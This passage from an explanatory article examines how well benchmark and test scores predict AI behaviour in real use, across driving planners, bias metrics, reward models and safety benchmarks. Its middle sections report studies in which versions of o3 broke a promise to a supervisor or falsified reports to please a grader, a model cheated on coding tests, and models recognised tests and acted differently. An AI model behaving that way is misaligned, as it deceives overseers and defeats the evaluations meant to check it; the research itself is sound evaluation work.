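| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 | 12% |

Models that show no failures in testing can thus fail at very different rates in use. Suppose one model fails in 0.2 per cent of uses and another in 0.002 per cent. Both will probably get through 100 test prompts without failing, but in a million uses the first will fail about 2,000 times and the second about 20. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this point about models with similar benchmark scores and recommends running each prompt many times.

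The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If 1,000 prompts consist of 100 requests in ten wordings each, and all wordings of a request pass or fail together, the test is equivalent to only 100 independent prompts, so the limit is 3 per cent. If the prompts are deliberate attacks, the limit applies to attacks of that kind and not to ordinary conversations. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives similar limits for AI agents on tasks with many steps, warns that audits do not test the assumptions behind them and that changing those assumptions can change the limits substantially.

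Testing alone is impractical for showing that a failure rate is very low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a mathematical proof covers all but a millionth of the inputs, the tests only have to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 on the remainder, which takes about 3,000 runs. This works only for programs for which somebody can produce such a proof.

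Another approach is to record how close each test came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a given prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. Two prompts can both pass a single test when one has a probability of one in 100 and the other one in a billion. The team took the ten highest probabilities in a small test set, fitted a line to how they increased with the number of prompts, and extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

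The method predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from test sets of 100 to 1,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some predictions missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method also assumes that test prompts come from the same source as prompts in use, so it can forecast rare failures of a familiar kind but not those that a new kind of user will provoke.

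## Controlled experiments in which the score stays good and behaviour differs

Worst-case proofs don't show how often real AI models score well and then fail. Experimenters can investigate this by holding a score fixed, or improving it, and measuring behaviour in situations the score doesn't cover.

### Same training, different random seed

Training a neural network starts from random numbers set by a "seed", so two runs with the same data and code but different seeds produce different networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the image classifier ResNet-50 with 50 different seeds. On the standard test photographs of ImageNet, a large public collection, the 50 networks averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7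 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the accuracies follow a normal curve, the best and worst networks would be about half a point apart on the ordinary photographs and 11 points apart on the pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not detectably correlate with its accuracy on the distorted ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many different networks fit the training data and pass the standard test equally well, and the seed determines which one training produces. Similarly, x + y = 10 is true for 5 and 5 and also for 9 and 1, so checking only the sum doesn't show whether the value of x is right.

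The 50 copies are comparable to repeated registrations with the same markers and equipment, where FRE does not show which registration went wrong. The team also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, which averaged 86.2 per cent on the standard test and beat ResNet-50 on all four distortions in the team's summary, by 12 to 42 points. The standard score ranked these two kinds of model correctly, although two is a very small number to judge from. It was uninformative only among copies whose scores were almost equal.

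A hospital may well buy a type of camera that its diagnostic software was not trained on. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on these 287 photographs than on the 3,712 in the standard test, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). A clinic with such a camera could therefore get a better or worse system by chance. The errors that matter to the clinic occur on photographs unlike those in the standard test, so it needs to test the system with its own camera.

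Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different random seeds. During training, the models' predictions became more alike, then less alike, then slowly more alike again, though the smaller models never fully recovered their earlier agreement. The models agreed less about rare words than common ones, so an average over ordinary text, which consists mostly of common words, can hide disagreement about rare ones. The experiment measured disagreement rather than error, so it does not show that any of these models would fail in use.

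Nearly equal scores can also hide a difference between models of different sizes. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored 94.5 and 95.0 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. When the information in the problems was thoroughly shuffled, they scored 56 and 70 per cent. That 14-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It would matter to a company whose users supply information in a jumbled order.

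### A better base model that gets worse after fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains this "base" model further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, taken from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving on every test as pretraining continued. After fine-tuning on a public set of conversations, however, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3 per cent worse than the version with 2.3 trillion on a test of instruction-following, and about 2 per cent worse on standard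 tests of reasoning and question answering. Its overall performance matched that of a version with 1.5 trillion tokens.

To find out why, the team trained much smaller models from scratch and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning, which also changes the parameters, showed the same pattern. At first, longer pretraining improves the base model faster than it increases the damage from later changes. Beyond some point the damage grows faster, and the final model gets worse. That point comes earlier when the changes to the parameters are larger.

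The versions of OLMo-1B in the first experiment came from a single run in which the learning rate (the size of each training step) fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens. The smaller experiments avoided this problem by ending every model's pretraining at a learning rate of zero.

Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a model with 7 billion parameters, even after 3 trillion tokens. But that model may not have been trained for long enough to show one. It had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B after the same number of tokens. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. If the decline depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, which the experiments do not establish, the larger model would reach the same point at about 17 trillion.

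The base model's score doesn't reflect damage that happens after the test, just as FRE doesn't reflect movement of the reference frame after registration. A loss of 2 or 3 per cent would rarely cause harm by itself, and a developer can detect it by testing the fine-tuned model. The main risk is to a company that picks a base model by its published scores and then fine-tunes it.

### Right once or right every time

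*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models answer easy questions. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The team gave each prompt to each of 18 models six times.

The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The team also calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, giving 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this score, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent.

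The stricter score penalises occasional mistakes heavily. If a model gets five of its six answers to a prompt right, four answers drawn from the six have a one in three chance of all being correct. One wrong answer out of 24 can therefore cut a family's score from 100 to 33 per cent.

Much of the drop from 97 to 86 per cent comes from requiring all 16 answers to be right. If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is higher because a model's errors cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, answered 97.8 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try and only 97.9 per cent when given four tries, because it missed nearly all of its problem prompts every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries.

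Asking a different model may not help either. In one family of spatial reasoning tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Of the 108 answers to that version, 78 were wrong, while the other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers. Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers. More reasoning before answering did little to reduce them, although it helped a great deal with mathematics.

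The single-try score worked well for choosing between models. It ranked the 18 models in almost the same order as the stricter score, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped, but it showed much smaller differences between them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

These error rates probably overstate the problem for everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development. People working without tools also made mistakes, answering the original version of each task correctly 90.8 per cent of the time. Nobody tested whether people could get all 16 answers right.

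Which score matters depends on how errors cause harm. A company that uses a model to read 10,000 photographs of electricity meters will get about 300 wrong readings at 97 per cent accuracy, whether or not the errors cluster, so the single-try score is the right one for that purpose. The stricter score is more relevant when one mistake ruins a long task, or when users stop checking after a few correct answers. A model that failed one version of a task usually got the other three right, so a benchmark with a single version of each task can miss errors on requests that look almost the same.

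### Learning to please the grader

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want gets the same score as one that does whatever the grader rewards, so the developers cannot tell from the score which kind they have trained.

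*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

In one experiment, the team made two copies of an early version and two of a late one. It trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents did not describe how any AI model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

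The team then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
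| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When both versions had learned from documents that the grader rewards honesty, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one (9 against 24 per cent), so it would look more honest in that test. When they had learned the opposite, the late version broke its promise more than twice as often as the early one. The same test could therefore rank the two versions either way, depending on what they had learned about the grader.

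A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, showed a similar pattern. The team also studied harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader's preference more often when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, whose preference the model followed changed much less between versions, so it is less likely that later versions were simply easier to influence with documents. The trend was clear in some sets of tasks but uncertain in others.

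Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, but it did poorly on the model trained to please users. They also tested it on a model that another group had trained by reinforcement learning until it cheated on coding tests. Changing the documents shifted that model's coding style towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

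The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from one run and mostly short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the team did not measure. The figures describe intermediate versions of o3, not the one OpenAI released.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to score well with its grader, so a good score from that grader is weak evidence about the model's behaviour where the grader rewards something different from what the developer wants. A model that falsified reports in real work could cause serious harm, though the experiments do not show how often that would happen.

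### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. If this happens throughout a benchmark, all the test items share the same error, so adding more items would not reduce it.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It calculated the probability that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, which would be 0.5 for a model that guessed. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest in its family. These figures do not show whether a model would consider unprompted that it might be in a test, or act on its conclusion.

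The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) describes experiments that strengthened or weakened the internal activity linked to recognising a test. In Qwen3, weakening it raised the rate at which the model carried out harmful tasks from 20 to 42 per cent. In QwQ, another open model, weakening it lowered the rate from 36 to 29 per cent, and strengthening it raised the rate to 56 per cent. A test could therefore make one model look safer than it is and another look more dangerous. But changing a model's internal activity can also affect other behaviour, so these figures do not measure the difference between tests and ordinary use.

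Results from other models suggest that tests can make a model look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment by Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing some features linked to suspicion of fake content made the model misbehave more and mention less often that it was being tested. According to Bharadwaj, the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models mention being tested more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. If so, part of the apparent safety improvement between models may come from better recognition of tests.

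By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that a model's statement that it is being tested has little effect on its behaviour. They tested eight open models on four benchmarks. When they compared answers to the same prompts with and without such a statement arising naturally in the model's reasoning, the share of answers in any category differed by at most 3.7 percentage points, pooled across models. Inserting a statement roughly a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect, but inserting one at the start shifted answers to political questions towards noncommittal ones by 11.3 points. Individual models sometimes shifted more, and shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the pooled results.

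These results may differ partly because what a model writes is a poor guide to what it has recognised. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. In all of them, internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, but at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness. Models were hardly more likely to mention a test when their internal activity looked more test-like. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless coding style more often in tests. After they suppressed every detectable mention of testing, use of that style still differed between tests and ordinary use by 7 points in one model and 65 points in another. The researchers trained these models to behave differently, so the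 sizes of the gaps do not carry over to ordinary models, but the experiment shows that the absence of such mentions is not evidence that a test is valid.

A model's behaviour may also depend on how it interprets the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B's compliance rate was 24 to 46 points higher when it described a prompt as a test of its abilities than when it described the prompt as a test of its limits. The prompts themselves may explain some of this difference, since some look more like a safety test than others.

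An evaluator therefore cannot correct for recognition by adding a fixed margin to the measured rate, because the size and direction of the error vary between models. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's output referred so often to being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

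## Correlations between convenient scores and outcomes across AI models

The experiments described so far mostly compared versions of a single model. Researchers can also score many models twice, once with a convenient test and once in conditions closer to real use, and correlate the two sets of scores. Because this comparison is between systems, a developer can use it to judge whether the convenient test identifies the better model.

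The correlation depends on which models the researchers include. A set with both useless and excellent models tends to give a high correlation, even if the test hardly distinguishes models of similar quality.

### Predicting a recorded trip and driving a car

A self-driving model can learn to steer by imitating recordings of an expert driver. The convenient way to test it is to play back other recordings and compare its steering with the expert's. Engineers call this open-loop testing because the model's steering never moves the car. In closed-loop testing, the model controls a car, usually in a simulator, so every mistake changes the input it receives next.

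Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models that differed in their training data, size and training method. They measured each model's average squared steering error on recorded trips, then let it drive in a simulated town it had not seen in training and measured the share of trips on which the car reached its destination. The correlation between steering error and this success rate was only 0.39 in absolute value.

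Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, the model that always crashed had made a large steering error in a turn. The error was too brief to affect the average much, but a single error like it can take a car off the road.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included stretches where the team had deliberately disturbed the steering. It reached 0.77 with recordings from three cameras, two of them pointing 30 degrees to the side. A side camera shows roughly what a driver would see after drifting off course. A model that makes small mistakes soon encounters such views, but forward-facing recordings of an expert's driving contain very few.

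Changing the error measure also strengthened the correlation. With the forward camera alone, the correlation was 0.61 for average absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight than squared error does. It was 0.65 for a measure that counted only how often the model confused left, right and straight ahead. Giving more weight to errors at high speed brought no further improvement.

The team then checked which measures would have picked the best driver in 12 small comparisons of two, three or four models. Squared error would have picked it in six, but a random choice would have been right in almost five, allowing for ties. Another measure, which counts how often the steering is off by more than a tenth of the correct angle, would have picked it in ten.

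Part of the remaining gap arises because good driving can be measured in several ways, which give different results. A model's average progress towards its destination had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance it drove between infractions such as collisions, so no measure of steering error could closely match both.

The coefficients are rough. For each measure, Codevilla and colleagues kept only the better half of the results, which probably lowered the correlations and means that each coefficient describes a slightly different set of models. They also tested every model at 11 stages of training, so the results are not independent.

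The correlation between a convenient score and outcomes can even be negative. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Planners receive two scores, each from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | Match with the recorded path | Driving in simulation |
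| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with a learned correction | 84 | 92 |

The correlation across the first six planners is −0.92. IDM, a formula more than twenty years old, follows the middle of a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. It may take a different lane from the human driver, which is safe but lowers its match with the recording. PDM-Open had the best match, although it receives only the middle of its route and its own recent motion, and no information about other vehicles. In simulation, its small errors build up until the car can leave the road.

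Adding PDM-Hybrid weakens the correlation to −0.55. This planner is PDM-Closed with a learned correction to the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The correction doubled the match with the recordings but did not change the driving score, because the simulated car steers only by the first two seconds of the path.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the simulated traffic follows rules similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. This cannot fully explain IDM's lead, because IDM still narrowly beat the best learned planner, 76 to 73, when the other vehicles simply repeated their recorded movements. The strong negative correlation is also based on only seven planners and mostly reflects a contrast between two types of design.

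*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) still describes open-loop and closed-loop performance as sometimes substantially misaligned. It cites evidence that a car's own current motion largely explains the usual open-loop scores, much as PDM-Open's result suggests. It also cites evidence that planners with strong open-loop scores still collide when other road users react to them.

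### Bias in a short test and in use

Older language software represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures, for example, whether the embeddings of male words are more similar to those of career words than the embeddings of female words are. It is convenient because researchers can run it without first building an application.

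Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts unequal treatment when models work out whom a pronoun refers to or detect hate speech. They altered embeddings to make them more or less biased, trained hundreds of models on them, and compared each WEAT score with the gap in performance between groups.

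With word2vec, a common type of embedding, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias in the pronoun task, which uses largely the same career words as WEAT. With fastText, which builds word embeddings partly from word fragments, WEAT had no significant correlation with that bias. The paper presents scatterplots but gives no overall correlation coefficient.

In the English hate speech task, one outcome was the gap between the share of abuse aimed at men that the detector caught and the share of abuse aimed at women that it caught. WEAT's correlation with this gap was moderately positive when the team altered finished embeddings and moderately negative when it altered the training text. The two correlations cancelled out in the combined results. A developer who edited the training text until the WEAT score improved could therefore have widened the gap.

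However, the test and the application often involved different words. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, recalculated the embedding scores using words from the applications' own test data. The new scores had moderate to high correlations with some measures of application bias and little or none with others. Some of the original failure therefore came from measuring the wrong bias, which can be fixed by choosing better words.

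Current language models write whole passages, so bias can appear in more ways. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, gave nine models a standard short test that measures how likely a model is to continue a phrase such as "accountant is" with a male or a female word. They then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for people learning English, each about a person in one of 40 occupations.

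They scored both kinds of output in three ways. "Skew" is the average excess of men over women, "neutrality" is the average imbalance within an occupation in either direction, and "stereotype" is how closely the imbalance follows the usual gender of each job. The choice of score matters because a model that made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man would have zero skew if the two kinds of job were equally common, but the worst possible neutrality and stereotype scores.

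The short test had no significant correlation with the longer texts on these measures. The model that was least biased on the short test was also the least biased in the longer texts no more often than expected by chance. In an earlier draft by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), the middle of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 was the least biased on all three short tests. It was the least biased in two of nine comparisons on longer texts, fewer than the three expected by chance.

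With only nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so the results cannot rule out a moderate relation. The comparison among the three writing tasks is more informative, because they were largely uncorrelated with one another. If bias in bedtime stories does not predict bias in language exercises, no single score can predict both, and a publisher of language exercises has to test language exercises. Lum and colleagues add that their own tasks have not been validated for practical decisions. They counted men and women in the texts and did not measure effects on readers.

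### Reward models that choose answers and reward models that train

A reward model is usually scored by its accuracy, which is how often it prefers the better of several answers. The outcome is the quality of the answers that developers get by using it.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to find the one correct answer among four. The team then used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to each question, a method called best-of-N selection. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills.

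The correlation is strong, but the reward models are slightly weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the team trained some of them itself from the same few base models. The team also chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers. Stronger ones got more of their 16 answers right, so the reward model's choice among them mattered less.

The results were different when Malik and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table calls a reward model "matched" if it came from the same family as the language model and had learned from similar prompts.

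| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Language model after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched, good | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, poor | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Mismatched | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The individual scores give a correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models. The three poor ones were deliberately trained on reversed preferences, and without them the correlation becomes −0.72. For the remaining 14, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-N results is still positive, at 0.65. A benchmark that is a good guide to best-of-N results can therefore be misleading for another use of the same reward models.

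The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, raised the language model's average only from 54.1 to 54.5, while one that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a base model that matches their own, instead of using that reward model directly.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results when used for training. Developers may have tuned their reward models to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues saw a possible sign of this, since scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own.

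### Why accuracy can miss a good teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tests one explanation for such results, that training depends on the gaps between a reward model's scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. The team trained a language model with each of six reward models and used the scores of another, high-quality reward model as a proxy for the true quality of its answers. The table shows how properties of the six reward models correlated with the gain in true quality after one pass through the training prompts.

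| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from a standard collection | −0.51 |
| Spread of the scores it gives | 0.83 |
| Average of accuracy and spread | 0.94 |

The negative correlations are partly due to the study's design. The team built one of the six reward models to rank every answer correctly but give them all nearly equal scores, and the language model trained with it improved slowly. Calculations from the paper's rank correlations show that leaving this reward model out raises the rank correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 for accuracy on the language model's own answers, and from −0.5 to −0.3 for accuracy on the standard collection.

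Five or six reward models are too few to determine the size of any of these correlations. But the difference between the two kinds of accuracy makes sense, because during training a reward model scores only the answers of the language model it is training. The reward model trained only on the standard collection was right 76 per cent of the time on that collection and 59 per cent on the language model's own answers. Public benchmarks measure the first kind of accuracy, since every reward model has to score the same fixed answers.

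How long training lasts also matters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its verdicts, optimized language models against those, and checked the results with the gold standard. True quality rose at first and then fell, a pattern they called overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, they described it with the formula

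R = d (α − β log d)

where R is the gain in true quality and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and original models. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it learned from. Whatever their values, the formula implies that if training continues to 2.7 times the distance at which quality peaks, the whole gain is gone.

Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and they also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that the same formula fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A simple parabola in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact curve. A developer would also struggle to calculate the peak in advance. *Revisiting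 scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects it.

Within a single training run, the reward model's score is a good guide only until the peak, so a correlation that a developer measures early in training may have the opposite sign later.

### Pretraining loss and task scores

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a language model predicts the next token in a text. Developers would like to use the loss of small models to forecast how well a large model will do on real tasks before they pay to train it.

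In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on such forecasts and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

This figure is not a correlation, and loss may still rank models correctly in many of the other cases. Suppose a task's answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right. If the tokens are independent, a model that gets each one right 50 per cent of the time solves 0.1 per cent of such tasks. That rises to 11 per cent of tasks at 80 per cent per token, 35 per cent at 90 per cent, and 60 per cent at 95 per cent. A straight line fitted to the weak models would badly underestimate the strong ones, even though a model with higher per-token accuracy always solves more tasks.

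A more gradual task score, such as the share of correct tokens, would remove the jump in this example. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the debate and reports that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularities but do not eliminate them. On some tasks, performance gets worse as models grow, or gets worse and then recovers, so the model with the lower loss can be the one that performs worse on the task.

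The same paper describes a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that loss does correspond to capability when models share the same pretraining data, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens. The condition is reasonable, since a model trained mainly on novels and one trained mainly on code could predict a news article equally well and still differ greatly in programming ability.

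Loss is thus most useful to a developer comparing designs on one dataset. It is much less useful to a customer comparing models from different companies, which seldom share their training data. Springer and colleagues found that the better of two base models can be the worse one after fine-tuning, so even the developer has to test again at that stage.

### Comparing the cases

| Convenient score | Outcome | Models | Correlation |
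| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering error, forward camera | Trips completed | 45 | 0.39 |
| Steering error, three cameras | Trips completed | 45 | 0.77 |
| Match with recorded path | Driving in simulation | 7 | −0.55 |
| WEAT | Unequal performance in applications | Hundreds | Negative to moderately positive |
| Short gender test | Gender balance in longer texts | 9 | Not significant |
| Reward model accuracy | Best-of-N results | 113 | 0.87 |
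| Reward model accuracy | Language model after training | 17 | 0.72 |
| The same, without three poor reward models | Language model after training | 14 | −0.72 |
| Pretraining loss | Task scores | Not stated | Close linear fit in 39% of cases |

The correlation is highest where the test and the use involve nearly the same task. In *RewardBench 2*, a reward model picks the best of four answers, and in best-of-N it picks the best of 16. The correlations that recovered did so because researchers made the test more like the use, using the views a drifting car would encounter or the words an application would process. The short gender test is least like the outcome it is compared with, because it stops after a single word.

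A low correlation does not always matter. Among the nine good, matched reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of about −0.26 with the result of training, but the nine results all lay within 1.2 points of one another, so a developer who picked a model at random would have done almost as well as one who picked the best. The correlation of 0.39 for steering error is much more serious, because models with similar steering errors include one that completes most of its trips and one that always crashes. A validation study should therefore report how much the outcome varies as well as the correlation.

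A benchmark that always ranks models correctly is an excellent guide to choosing between them, but almost no help in finding the chosen model's mistakes. Suppose one model fails on 5 per cent of requests and another on 10 per cent. If people use the two equally often, knowing which model wrote an answer explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in whether answers fail.

Finding individual errors requires a score for each answer. Reward models provide one, but the correlation of 0.87 describes averages over many questions. The top-ranked reward model in *RewardBench 2* still preferred a wrong answer on about 15 per cent of factual prompts and 34 per cent of prompts with precise instructions. Steering error cannot serve as a warning on the road because calculating it requires the correct steering angle, which the model is used to predict.

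## What safety benchmark scores measure

Researchers can seldom check safety benchmark scores against an outcome, as they did for driving tests and reward models, because nobody keeps a full count of the harm each model does. They have instead mostly studied why some models score higher than others.

Psychologists face the same problem with personality tests. They judge a test by its construct validity, which is how well its scores support claims about the trait it is meant to measure. FRE has good construct validity as a measure of how well the markers fit but very little as a measure of accuracy at the tumour.

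In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences. Only 8.1 per cent concerned alignment, which covers qualities such as harmlessness. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition. Of all the benchmarks reviewed, only 16 per cent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

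Just over half of the reviewed papers (53.4 per cent) presented evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, including a designer's suggestion that the test captured users' intentions better. Fewer (31.2 per cent) met the stricter standard of comparing their results with a more realistic setting. The percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read.

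### What 210 safety benchmarks test

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks made specifically for AI safety. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) test only risks that the designers had already identified, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of risk, for instance by automatically varying the prompts, and only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. In 143 benchmarks, the model answers a single message, so these benchmarks don't test what happens when a user gradually steers a long conversation towards something dangerous.

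The scoring is also coarse. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79 per cent) report a pass or fail rate as their main result, which gives an insult the same weight as working instructions for a weapon. Only 36 grade severity, and only 14 of those justify their grades with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The team classified the benchmarks by hand and regards its counts as indicative.

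### Weighting refusals by how often people ask

A refusal rate does not depend on how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues corrected for this with a simple formula:

harmful requests answered = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

The refusal rates come from a public benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with a chatbot. The table shows the result for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model.

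| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Requests per 1,000 | Answered per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59.3 | 11.5 |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. A summary table elsewhere in the paper has the refusal rates for violence and sexual content the other way round, and its two printed results do not follow from the formula. Recalculating from the rates in that table gives about 1.5 in 1,000 for violence and 9 in 1,000 for sexual content.)

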